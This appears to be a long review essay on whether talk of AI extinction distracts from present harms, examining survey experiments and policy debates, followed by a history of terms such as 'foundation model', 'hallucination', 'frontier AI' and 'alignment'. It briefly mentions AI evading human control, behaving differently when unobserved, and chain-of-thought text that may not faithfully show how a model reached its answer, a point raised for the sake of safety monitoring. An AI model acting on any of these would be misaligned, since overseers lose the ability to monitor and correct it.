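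The idea that talk of extinction distracts from present harms is older than ChatGPT and still current. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* thought that stories about superintelligence, though important, might distract people from more pressing matters. Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026) quotes Bender telling the BBC that companies' warnings draw attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers.

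In its strongest form, the argument runs roughly as follows.

1. AI already does serious harm, and governments and companies could reduce much of it now.
2. People have limited attention, time and money for dealing with AI's risks.
3. Talk of extinction takes some of these away from present harms.
4. They would do more good if people spent them on present harms.

Therefore, people with influence should talk less about extinction.

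Experiments mainly test whether talk of extinction takes attention away from present harms. Even if it does, that may not be a bad thing, because the risk of extinction could warrant the attention. Critics therefore also need to show that present harms deserve it more.

Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, made the most careful case for this concern. They argued that if signatories of the extinction statement think existing systems or their immediate successors could kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. If the danger instead depends on an unforeseeable scientific advance, they argued, harms that people can already reduce should come first. They also expected people to do terrible things with AI's help well before AI could do them alone, and thought the rules industry leaders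 proposed against rogue systems would give those leaders more power.

The dilemma leaves out a middle position, that the danger is ten years away and the precautions will take ten years to prepare. Lazar and colleagues partly allowed for this, since they wanted institutions that would reduce present risks and be ready for new ones.

Hanna and Bender went further and called the idea of machines going rogue a fantasy, partly because they held that language models can't reason. That claim looks much weaker now that systems built on language models have proved new theorems, but the argument Lazar and colleagues made doesn't depend on it.

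### Readers, legislators, funders and researchers

Extinction talk could distract several groups, and a finding about one may not apply to another. Newspaper readers might stop worrying about biased software. Legislators might spend their time on imaginary systems, which was Hanna and Bender's main fear. Hanna and Bender complained that companies' research reports misdirect regulators and called the voluntary promises that AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 toothless. *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026) compares AI companies with the American cigarette makers who met in 1953 and decided to answer evidence of harm by asking for more research. On this account, AI companies answer such evidence by continually bringing up future risks.

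Some legislators agree that talk of extinction can crowd out present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords called fears for human existence exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and disinformation. The same article objects that a focus on immediate harms also leaves out how AI may affect people in poorer countries.

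Funders might pay for work on extinction instead of work on discrimination, and researchers might choose extinction for the funding or because they find it more exciting. A week after the Nature editorial, the Washington Post reported that elite universities had become "fixated on the AI apocalypse" and quoted critics who thought students and researchers were obsessed with one kind of catastrophe.

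Experts don't seem to share a single main worry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 of them to choose the three risks that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030 from a list of 24. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 per cent, followed by the concentration of power at 23.5 per cent and disinformation at 22.1 per cent. Dangerous capabilities were chosen by 21.6 per cent. Random choices would have given each risk 12.5 per cent, so the top risk was chosen only about twice as often as chance would predict. But the panel included specialists in different risks, which makes some spread likely, and experts are not necessarily funded to study the risks that worry them most.

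### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether talk of extinction distracts readers from AI's present harms. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* describes three online experiments with 10,800 participants in all. The first, on 1 February 2024, had 3,000 Americans. The second, on 21 May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, on 13 June, had 4,800 Americans.

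Hoes and Gilardi randomly divided the participants into four groups. One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read five about present problems, a third read five about AI's benefits, and the last read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in writing quality.

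Participants then rated statements about catastrophic risks, present risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated how likely AI was to cause each outcome or be capable of causing it. This question combined likelihood with capability, though AI might be capable of something it never does. In the second experiment, Hoes and Gilardi therefore asked two separate questions: how likely each outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be. The third experiment used all three questions.

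The table gives the effect of the extinction headlines. A positive number means that people who read them gave higher ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Effect | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | under 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | under 0.01 |
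| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually take a value below 0.05 as good evidence of an effect. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and three or four of the 69 P values would probably fall below 0.05 even if no headline had any effect. The adjusted values correct for this by making the standard stricter.

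The extinction headlines made people somewhat more inclined to think AI could cause a catastrophe. The effect of 0.28 is about 7 per cent of the range of a five-point scale, which is small, though perhaps not for five headlines. Six of the last seven numbers in the table are positive, whereas they should all be negative if the headlines had distracted people from present harms. Only one of the six is clearly distinguishable from chance. In February, reading about extinction seems to have made people slightly more worried about present harms too.

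The exception is the fall of 0.42 in the perceived impact of present harms in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance after adjustment. The June result makes it look like a fluke. The June estimate was +0.11, with an unadjusted P value of 0.45. That implies a margin of error of about 0.29, so the true effect in June probably lay between −0.18 and +0.40, far from −0.42. The experiments did differ, though. Half the people in May were British, and each participant rated one statement of each kind in May but all of them in June.

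People in every group thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe. The June participants rated the two about equally for impact if they occurred, although one would expect them to rate the end of humanity higher than job losses. Perhaps many of them gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad, or rated a catastrophe's impact lower because they doubted it would happen. Either would make the impact ratings a less sensitive test.

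Comparing people who read about extinction with people who read nothing can also understate crowding out, because a newspaper that runs an article about extinction may drop one about faulty hiring software to make room for it. Measuring that loss would require a comparison with people who read about present harms. In addition, participants had already lived through a year of extinction stories. If that year had lowered concern about bias in all four groups, the experiment couldn't have detected it.

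Like most pollsters, Hoes and Gilardi also asked people how concerned they were about dangers the survey had raised, which does not measure how much attention people pay to those dangers. Hoes describes the finding more cautiously in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* than in the paper's title, concluding that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically reduce alertness to present ones.

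### A panic that did not happen in the Netherlands

In *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?*, Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues (2025) followed Dutch adults through most of 2023 as they read whatever they normally read. People rarely read five alarming headlines in a row and then answer questions about them. In sociology, a moral panic is a fairly short period in which many people come to see something as a grave threat to society and exaggerate the danger. Sociologists usually think the news media play a large part in starting one, but they have seldom checked whether audiences adopt the media's view.

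Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from 11 Dutch news organisations, published between January and October 2023. They also surveyed the same people four times over those months, beginning with 1,212 usable respondents and ending with 750. To estimate how much ChatGPT news each person had seen, they combined the two sources:

exposure = ln( Σ days per week the person used an outlet × articles on ChatGPT in that outlet )

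The sum includes all the outlets over the four weeks before each survey, counting a newspaper and its website separately. The logarithm keeps a few very heavy readers from dominating the result.

News exposure did help people find out that ChatGPT existed. The share who had heard of it rose from 56 per cent at the start of the year to 88 per cent in the autumn. Among otherwise average people who hadn't yet heard of it, the model predicts that 45 per cent of those with low news exposure would learn of it by the next survey, compared with 54 per cent of those with high exposure.

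People whose usual outlets were more negative about ChatGPT didn't become significantly more negative about its effect on society, and those whose outlets described it in stronger terms didn't come to expect a larger effect. The overall tone of the coverage stayed level, while the share of negative sentences fell and the share of neutral ones rose.

Dubèl and colleagues also found that people's views became slightly more favourable over time, but this depends on the starting point. Their statistical model compares each answer with the same person's previous one, so the trend begins with the survey of March and April. On a scale from 1 (ChatGPT will make society worse) to 7 (ChatGPT will make society better), the average was 3.58 in the first survey, 3.32 in the spring, 3.54 in the summer and 3.59 in the autumn. Views therefore seem to have dipped and recovered rather than steadily improved.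 The dip came around the time of the pause letter, but some respondents had only just heard of ChatGPT, and including their answers could also have changed the average.

The Dutch surveys found only a brief dip of a quarter of a point, which is not a moral panic, so they can't show what the media would do during one. They also measured the tone of sentences about ChatGPT rather than whether an article was about extinction or discrimination. They are only indirect evidence against the distraction argument, because they cast doubt on the assumption that people readily adopt the fears they find in the news.

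Dubèl and colleagues suggest that a panic may not have happened yet. Earlier panics were often about children, and few children were using ChatGPT much in 2023.

### Jobs and children

Two years later, children had become one of the subjects most likely to move people to act. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested 18 short messages about AI on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving everything a high mark, as some of the Zurich participants may have done.

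Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by those about children, with little difference among the three messages on children. Existential risk came last. In the detailed results it was worst or second worst in most demographic groups and fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the abstract calls it the weakest theme in all groups. Three messages are a small sample for a theme. One unpopular line about an AI therapist pulled down the average for mental health, while the other two messages on that theme came out about even.

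People chose the messages they thought would make them sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody checked whether they would. The method also gives only relative scores, so a message about extinction could persuade many people and still come last if messages about jobs persuaded more. And because the method makes people choose between themes, it can't show whether the themes compete when people don't have to choose.

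Trippenbach and colleagues want to mobilise the public, and two of them work for the Seismic Foundation, which looks for groups likely to act on AI risk. They take the danger of extinction seriously. They hope that anger about AI's effects on jobs and children will lead to independent audits, testing before release and legal liability, which would also guard against catastrophe. They have an interest in finding a message that works, but no obvious reason to want to find that the danger they fear most is the hardest to convince the public about.

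Internet searches fit their result. Searches for "AI extinction" were rare even at their peak in May 2023, when the extinction statement came out. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero until August 2025, when the press reported the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had used a chatbot. If the public has never given extinction much attention, the topic can't have drawn much attention away from other issues.

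### Whether present harms deserve the attention more

Price objected to the Nature editorial on different grounds. He didn't try to show that extinction talk leaves attention to other harms intact. He argued that a possible disaster on this scale deserves attention even if it is unlikely, a rule he calls "big bang, low bar". Suppose a precaution costs c and would remove a share r of a risk that has probability p and would cause a loss L. In simple terms, the precaution is worth taking if

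r × p × L > c

A larger potential loss justifies acting at a lower probability. Price's example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986, killing seven people, after managers overruled engineers who had warned about its seals in cold weather. With eight billion lives at stake, a probability more than a billion times lower would justify the same precaution. So those who want to set the risk aside carry a heavier burden of proof than those who want to study it, and Price thought Nature's editors had nowhere near the expertise to meet it.

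One objection is that anyone could then demand unlimited precautions by describing a large enough disaster. Price accepts this in principle but replies that the probabilities experts give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. The median estimate in the 2023 AI Impacts survey was 5 per cent, which supports him on what experts believe, whether or not their forecasts are reliable.

He answers Lazar and colleagues less well. Their objection is mostly about r. If the dangerous systems depend on an unforeseeable advance, work done now may remove very little of the risk, even if p is high. Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, recommends working on near and distant risks together, partly to avoid wasteful specialisation.

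Some work on one kind of risk may reduce the other. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political harm AI does now could make other threats to humanity's existence worse. If so, someone who cares only about extinction still has a reason to deal with present harms. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, also argued for discussing both kinds of risk. But a grant-maker with money for only one project still has to choose which to fund.

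### Committees and budgets

The Zurich experiments make it unlikely that a few headlines about extinction would reduce voters' concern about present harms, but they don't show whether extinction takes up time that legislators would otherwise spend on those harms. For example, a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings on AI might spend four of them on extinction instead of hiring software. Extinction would then have displaced a present harm, even if every voter were as worried about hiring software as before.

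The fullest attempt to assess the institutional claims is a philosophical paper, *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025). It lists four effects that critics attribute to extinction talk: more hype and investment, policy discussions dominated by technology executives, companies steering debate towards the future, and politicians legislating for systems that don't exist yet. For each, it examines whether the effect has happened, whether extinction talk caused it, and whether it would draw attention from present harms.

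They find little support for any of the four. Investment in generative AI rose almost eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. Executives dominate policy in many industries, including tobacco and energy, where they usually play down risks. As for politicians, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems and vetoed one on catastrophic risk.

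These are good reasons to doubt that present harms have been forgotten, but critics can still argue that talk of extinction weakened the response to them. Newsom might have signed stronger bills on current harms if lobbyists and legislators hadn't spent months fighting over catastrophe, or the fight might have made him keener to show that he was doing something. We can't tell which from the laws he signed. Swoboda and colleagues accept that some trade-offs are real, since removing prejudice from training data may do nothing to stop a system escaping control. One of them works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so they are not neutral about whether extinction talk does harm.

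An experiment on institutions would be hard to run because researchers can't randomly assign parliaments to hear about extinction. They could instead compare similar committees or foundations that took up the subject at different times, and see whether their hearings and grants on discrimination, privacy and labour fell afterwards. They would need to look at amounts as well as shares, since a foundation can add money for work on extinction without taking any from work on present harms.

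## How the words for these systems fell behind them

Critics who accused governments of being distracted by the risk of extinction often objected to the term "frontier AI", which English-language news had hardly used before 2018 and which came to suggest danger only in 2023. "Hallucination" once meant a useful technique for sharpening blurry photographs. "Alignment" and "superintelligence" are older than the chatbots people now apply them to. Such words matter when comparing AI's abilities with its safety, because people can use them to imply a boast or a warning without having to defend it.

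### How to date a lag

A vocabulary lag is the time between when a thing appears and when people have a settled word for it. "Settled" can mean several things, so it helps to look for five dates: when the thing appeared, when someone named it, when the people using the name agreed on a definition, when a dictionary included the name, and when a government used it in a law or official order. Some of these events may never happen.

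"Foundation model" is a good term to test this on because the people who coined it explained what they were doing. The Stanford University report *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues, 2021) used it for any model that developers train on broad data and can adapt to a wide range of tasks.

| Stage | Date | Event |
|---|---|---|
| The thing appears | 2018 | Google develops BERT, a language model that others adapt to many tasks |
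| | May 2020 | OpenAI researchers publish the GPT-3 paper |
| The name | August 2021 | The Stanford report introduces "foundation model" |
| Official use | April 2023 | Britain announces £100 million for a Foundation Model Taskforce |
| Reuse of the definition | July 2023 | A paper on regulation quotes Stanford's wording |
| Official order | October 2023 | An American executive order covers some foundation models and gives numerical limits |

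The term "foundation model" came 15 months after GPT-3 but almost three years after BERT, so how late it was depends on which model counts as the first. Bommasani and colleagues date the change to about 2019, when adapting BERT or a similar model became the normal way to work on language.

Before the term "foundation model" was coined, researchers called GPT-3 a language model or a pretrained model, and both names were accurate. But they lacked a word for its role as the unfinished base of many different products, a role that had only recently become common. Once coined, the term took another 26 months to appear in an American executive order, though politics may explain that delay better than language does.

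A dictionary entry is a poor guide to how specialists use a term. The Cambridge Dictionary added "large language model" in 2023 (University of Cambridge, 2023). That July, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) wrote in *Frontier AI Regulation* that the term was already becoming outdated, because several leading "language models" could also process images.

### The case for "foundation", and against it

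Bommasani and colleagues had found a problem with each existing term. "Language model" was too narrow, since developers were using the same methods on images and proteins. "Self-supervised model" described only a way of training in which the answers come from the data itself, as when a program guesses a missing word. "General-purpose model" covered the range of uses but left out the further work a model needs before it is useful.

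The Stanford centre spent several weeks choosing a name and held a tournament among candidates that included "polymodel", "inframodel" and "pluripotent model". According to Bommasani and Liang (2021), in *Reflections on Foundation Models*, "foundation" won because builders lay a foundation first and it is no use until they build on it. They also felt that most of the other terms failed to convey how carefully developers ought to build these models, so the name reflected a concern for safety from the start. They avoided "foundational" because it suggests basic principles, whereas a foundation can be shaky, as they thought the existing models were.

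Many other researchers took the name "foundation models" as a boast. Jitendra Malik (2021), in *Response on "Foundation Models"*, argued that intelligence needs contact with the physical world and called models trained on text "castles in the air". Marcus and Davis (2021), in *Has AI found a new Foundation?*, thought a foundation should be as dependable as an operating system. They had given GPT-3 a story about a thirsty person with a cold who absentmindedly adds a teaspoon of grape juice to a glass of cranberry juice, and GPT-3 continued it by having the person drink the juice and die. They also quoted Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech, who called the name a brilliant "PR stunt" because it presented the models as inevitable, and Emily Bender, who feared that exaggerated claims would crowd out all other research. Bender's complaint resembles the distraction argument, except that she worried about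 diverting research effort rather than public concern.

Part of this criticism is now out of date. Marcus and Davis wrote that foundation models were "lousy at arithmetic" and had no natural way to use a database. Models now do both routinely. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (Ravindran, Venkataraghavan and colleagues, 2026) describes how about 10,000 coordinated AI agents solved a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow in 88 hours. People have evidently built a good deal on these models. The complaint about reliability holds up better, because models that solve hard problems still make confident mistakes.

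Some critics also suspected Stanford of renaming the technology to give it a fresh start, as Tech Brew's *At Stanford’s “foundation models” workshop, large language model debate resurfaces* (2021) reported. The term "large language model" had acquired awkward associations eight months earlier, when Google parted with Timnit Gebru. Bommasani and Liang accepted that earlier criticism might get lost, but they argued that the word "foundation" made the criticism more serious, because a fault in a foundation spreads to everything above it. Later events mostly support them, since governments that adopted the term used it to identify models that needed extra scrutiny.

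### "Hallucination"

The word "hallucination" had already changed from praise to criticism in AI research before large language models existed. In 2000, computer vision researchers used it for software that added plausible detail to a low-resolution picture, which they considered an achievement. It later came to mean a fault, such as a caption that mentions an object missing from the photograph. By 2017, researchers were describing translation programs that wrote fluent sentences unrelated to the original text, and this became a standard example of hallucination in language. Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta trace this history in *AI Hallucinations* (2024).

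Maleki and colleagues searched 14 databases for definitions of "hallucination" in papers published between January 2013 and October 2023. They found 3,753 records and kept 333 that gave a definition or borrowed one from another paper. Some papers probably appear more than once, because databases such as PubMed and MEDLINE overlap. They found no agreed definition, even within translation, where researchers had defined hallucinations as "fluent but irrelevant", "fluent but inadequate", and "abnormal and unrelated".

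Because of these differences, two teams could report quite different hallucination rates for the same summaries without either making a mistake. Researchers who study summaries often count anything the source document doesn't support as a hallucination. Under the Cambridge Dictionary's new definition, an AI hallucinates when it "produces false information". Suppose a chatbot summarises an article that wrongly gives the population of Leeds as two million. If the summary repeats the figure, it is a hallucination only under the dictionary's definition, because the figure is false but matches the source. If the summary adds that Leeds is in Yorkshire, which is true but not in the article, only the researchers would count that as a hallucination.

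Before ChatGPT, hardly anyone outside computer science had defined "hallucination" as it applies to AI. Once doctors began using chatbots, some psychiatric researchers objected to the term. They argued that a hallucination is a perception without a stimulus, and a language model that invents a reference hasn't perceived anything. They also thought it unfair to people with schizophrenia to name a machine's errors after a symptom of their illness.

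Several researchers prefer "confabulation", which in medicine means a false account given without intent to deceive, often to fill a gap in memory. It fits a chatbot better because it describes something produced rather than perceived. But Maleki and colleagues point out that confabulation is also a symptom of human illness, so the term does little to answer the complaint about stigma. They favour terms such as "fabrication", though in ordinary English that suggests a deliberate lie. Other proposals are "AI mirage", which treats the illusion as the reader's, and "bullshit", in the philosophical sense of talk produced without concern for its truth.

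The Cambridge Dictionary (2023) made "hallucinate" its word of the year for 2023, but said people call such mistakes by AI "hallucinations or confabulations", without settling on either term. Henry Shevlin, an AI ethicist at Cambridge, noted that earlier words for misinformation, such as "rumour" and "fake news", refer to things people produce, whereas "hallucinate" describes the AI as having an experience.

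Like "confabulation", "hallucination" also misleadingly suggests a lapse from a normal state in which the system represents things accurately. A language model produces true and false sentences by the same process, so a user who thinks of the false ones as occasional lapses may trust the rest too much. Still, the word gave the public a short, memorable name for a real weakness. Searches for "hallucinate" on Dictionary.com rose 46 per cent in a year, and people who look it up at least learn that chatbots make things up.

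### "Frontier AI"

The adjective "frontier" had long been a compliment. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023), a blog post on the phrase's history, cites the Oxford English Dictionary, which defines the adjective as pioneering and innovative. A search of news archives found the phrase "frontier AI" from about 2018, often in Chinese sources and with no suggestion of danger. In March 2018, China Daily used it to report a minister's plan to train more scientists.

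The term "frontier AI" took on a sense of danger in July 2023, when Anderljung and colleagues defined frontier AI models as "highly capable foundation models that could possess dangerous capabilities", meaning abilities that might severely threaten public safety. Their examples included helping an amateur make a biological weapon and evading human control. They chose "could" to include untested models, because they wanted developers to follow safety rules before anyone knew whether a model was dangerous. But a regulator can't easily check what a model could turn out to do. Anderljung and colleagues admitted that the definition was too imprecise for regulation and suggested starting with models that had taken a very large amount of computation to train.

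The British government adopted the term almost at once. By September it had renamed its Foundation Model Taskforce the Frontier AI Taskforce and explained the new name in nearly the same words. Within five months, the taskforce had replaced a term based on how a model is used with one based on the harm it might do. Few other changes of vocabulary in these years show a move towards safety so plainly.

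The emphasis on danger didn't last, at least in the definitions. Also in July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum and defined frontier models as those that surpass the most advanced existing ones. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, companies signed commitments that defined frontier AI as general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, also uses that definition. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) likewise defines the term by capability, without fixed thresholds, and mentions that such models may cause major risks.

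A definition based on relative capability is easier to apply, because people can compare test scores without first proving that a model is dangerous. But a model drops out of the category when better ones overtake it, even if it can still do everything that made people worry. The best models will also always count as frontier models, however harmless they are.

Jack Stilgoe, who works on responsible innovation, complained before the Bletchley summit that the government had let industry set the agenda and that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI". The Chinese examples from 2018 show that OpenAI did not invent the phrase. Stilgoe was closer to the truth about what it had come to mean, since *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, four of them affiliated with OpenAI and others with Google DeepMind and Microsoft. Gina Helfrich's *The harms of terminology* (2024) urged people to reject "so-called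 'frontier AI'". Ravindran and colleagues summarise the general objection as a charge that the term is hype, because it describes something hypothetical and draws attention from AI's actual harms towards existential risk.

The charge was fair as a criticism of the July 2023 definition, whose proponents thought that no model then in use appeared to have such dangerous capabilities. It is less fair as a criticism of a definition based on relative capability, which always applies to some existing models. But many people who heard "frontier AI" in late 2023 probably kept associating it with catastrophe, regardless of later definitions.

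### Is GPT-4 a frontier model?

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (Gupta, Walker and colleagues, 2024) compared the terms and limits in seven documents that influenced AI policy. The next table gives six of them and adds how each applies to GPT-4. OpenAI did not disclose how much computation it used to train GPT-4, so the paper cites an outside estimate of 2.2 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

| Document | Term | Computation above | Parameters above | GPT-4, by computation |
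|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford report, 2021 | Foundation | No figure | No figure | Included |
| Anderljung and colleagues, 2023 | Foundation, frontier | 10²⁶ | No figure | Too small |
| US executive order, 2023 | Dual-use foundation | 10²⁶ | 10 billion | Too small |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | General-purpose | 10²⁵ | 1 billion | Included |
| Senator Mitt Romney and others, 2024 | Frontier, general-purpose | 10²⁶ | No figure | Too small |
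| Scott Wiener's California bill, 2024 | Frontier | 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ | No figure | Depends on the figure |

GPT-4's estimated training computation was more than twice the European limit and less than a quarter of the American one. The estimate would have to be at least 2.2 times too high for GPT-4 to fall below the European limit, or at least 4.5 times too low for it to exceed the American one.

The other definitions of "frontier" add to the confusion, because whether GPT-4 qualifies depends on the definition and the date, even though the model hasn't changed. If the word refers to relative capability, GPT-4 was a frontier model when OpenAI released it and isn't one now. If it refers to danger, GPT-4 was not one in July 2023, assuming Anderljung and colleagues were right about the models then in use.

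Specialised systems cause a similar difficulty. Researchers once used a drug-discovery program to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues excluded such programs because they are narrow, and thought more targeted rules would suit them better. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* includes models at the frontier of specialised domains, so a program like this could qualify today if it were the best of its kind.

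The documents disagree slightly less than the comparison suggests. The European limit of 10²⁵ identifies general-purpose models that the law presumes to carry "systemic risk" and therefore holds to stricter duties; it doesn't determine whether a model is general-purpose. Anderljung and colleagues offered computation as a rough first guide and expected it to change.

Gupta and colleagues' deeper objection is that neither size nor computation measures what a model can do. They compare two programs that find the part of a picture a phrase refers to. The one with 170 million parameters scored 81.7 on a standard test, while the one with 3 billion scored 73.4. This is good evidence that a small model can beat a large one at a single task, but it counts less against rules for general-purpose models, because supporters of those rules worry about a wide range of abilities in one system. The objection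 about efficiency is harder to answer. In less than a year, researchers made one kind of image classifier more accurate with 42 per cent less computation. If that continues, models as capable as those a fixed limit on computation was meant to cover will fall below it.

### "Alignment" and "superintelligence"

The terms "ultraintelligent machine" and "superintelligence" were coined for systems that didn't exist, so the people defining them had no borderline cases to deal with. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could far surpass any human at every intellectual activity. Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* defined its subject as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest.

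"Alignment" grew out of the same concern. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) quotes the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which helped found the field, on the need for early research into "aligning future AI systems with our interests". The institute reasoned that people would find it hard to state everything they want, and that a very capable system given an incomplete objective would probably have incentives that conflict catastrophically with their real wishes. Aligning a system meant getting its objectives right, preferably before anyone built it.

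By 2022 OpenAI was applying the word "aligned" to a program people could use. Ouyang and colleagues described GPT-3 as not aligned with its users, meaning that it often failed to do what users asked. They judged their improved model largely by whether contractors preferred its answers.

The meaning of "alignment" had moved from a system's objectives to its answers. Alignment had also become a matter of degree, which developers could measure and improve from one version to the next, whereas earlier writers had feared a single failure that nobody could fix. A model can be aligned in one sense but not the other. A weak program that ignores instructions is badly aligned with its users but threatens no one. A chatbot whose answers contractors like may reveal little about how a much more capable system would behave when nobody was checking.

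The newer usage was reasonable, since researchers needed something to practise on and methods that work on chatbots may help with stronger systems. But a reader may mistake news of better "alignment" for an answer to the older worry. "AI safety" is similarly ambiguous. *What Is AI Safety?* cites a 2022 overview that used "AI safety" and "AGI (artificial general intelligence) safety" interchangeably, while admitting that the first term could mean other things. Field's survey found that even many AI experts don't know the ideas behind the older meaning.

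"Superintelligence" changed later and in a different way, becoming a name for something companies hope to build and sell. In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team to work out how to control a superintelligence, which it thought might arrive within the decade. In 2025 Meta named its AI division Superintelligence Labs and promised "personal superintelligence", an assistant that would help each user with their own aims. Bostrom had used the word for something very different, an intellect that outdoes humanity at nearly everything.

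Uneven progress has also made the word "superintelligence" ambiguous. The agents that solved the problem in fluid flow did what mathematicians had failed to do for generations. Two people who agree about every test result could still disagree about whether this is superintelligence. One may reasonably call it superintelligence in mathematics, while the other may reserve the word for a system that is far better than people in virtually every domain.

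### "Understands", "thinks", "believes"

In December 2022, just after ChatGPT's launch, Murray Shanahan of Imperial College London warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that everyday words such as "knows" can mislead when applied to these programs. Strictly speaking, he argued, a program that answers "Neil Armstrong" when asked who first walked on the Moon has produced the words most likely to follow that question, given the text it learned from. A person who believes something can check it against the world and change their mind, and he thought a language model by itself could not do anything comparable.

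Shanahan didn't want to ban the shorthand. People say that a watch doesn't realise the clocks have changed, and nobody is misled. He thought a program that can hold a conversation was more likely to mislead, because people are tempted to take the words literally. He also distinguished the model from larger systems that contain it. Those systems may look things up or use a camera, and the words could become more appropriate for them.

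Long before ChatGPT, the philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason to keep using words like "wants" and "thinks" for machines. It is easier to predict a chess program's next move by supposing that it "wants" to protect its queen than by following its calculations. Dennett called this the intentional stance, and it requires no opinion about what goes on inside the program. Someone who takes it can also say that ChatGPT "thinks" a date is wrong, because this makes its answers easier to predict.

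Other replies rest on evidence about what models learn. In one experiment, researchers trained a small model only to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. They found a representation of the board inside it, and when they altered this, the model's moves changed. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, a review of the risks of human-like language, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) object that finding information inside a model doesn't show that the model uses it. That is often true, but the change in moves is evidence that the Othello model did use its representation of the board. Some philosophers go further and hold that a word gets its meaning from its relations to other words and the inferences it supports. On that view, a model trained on text could grasp at least part of what words mean.

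Opponents of this view require more than structure. Some cognitive scientists hold that language models "don't know anything" in the human sense, because they have no grasp of truth, and that crediting them with knowledge is dangerous. Freire and colleagues conclude that human-like output alone doesn't justify talk of a human-like mind, and they think current models reason less robustly than people do. The mathematical proofs of 2026 make it harder to deny that systems built on these models reason at all, but they don't settle whether anything in those systems believes the conclusions.

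Human-like descriptions of these systems have become more common in the abstracts of computer-science papers, according to a count by Ibrahim and Cheng that Freire and colleagues cite. But Ryazanov and colleagues found that the share of such descriptions on popular news sites fell after ChatGPT's launch. Kambhampati and colleagues object to "chain of thought", the usual name for the text a model writes before its answer. They prefer "intermediate computations", because the text may not be a faithful record of how the model reached the answer, and they argue that the human term has led even experts to overestimate models. This matters in practice to safety researchers, because anyone who monitors a model by reading its "thoughts" needs to know whether they accurately describe how it reached its answer.

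Freire and colleagues sort 21 risks of treating AI as human into five groups. People may trust a system's answers too much, become emotionally attached to it, let it make decisions for them, or blame it for what its makers did. Institutions may do some of the same things on a larger scale.

### Whether the choice of word changes anyone's judgement

Most of these risks are plausible, but few researchers have tested whether a word causes them. That would require describing the same system to different people in different words. Petersen and Almor came closest when they presented AI systems either as agents or as instruments and asked people about cases in which AI had done harm. The description affected how people divided responsibility between the system and its creators. This matters for safety, because a company may benefit if the public blames the chatbot.

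In a related study in the review, Colombatto, Birch and Fleming found that people who credited ChatGPT with more intelligence were more likely to take its advice, while those who credited it with feelings were, if anything, slightly less likely to. The study doesn't show which caused which, since someone who has had good advice from ChatGPT may decide that it is intelligent. It does suggest that "knows" and "reasons" are more closely linked to excessive trust than "feels" is, although claims about feelings, such as Blake Lemoine's, get more publicity.

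In three experiments with 1,372 people, Shaw and Nave let participants consult an AI assistant on questions that have a tempting wrong answer. They secretly varied whether its advice was right. Good advice raised people's scores, and bad advice lowered them below the scores of people with no assistant. Consulting the assistant also made people more confident, even when it had led them to the wrong answer. The results are worrying, but Shaw and Nave didn't vary how they described the assistant, so people might have deferred to it just as much if it had been called a "text predictor".

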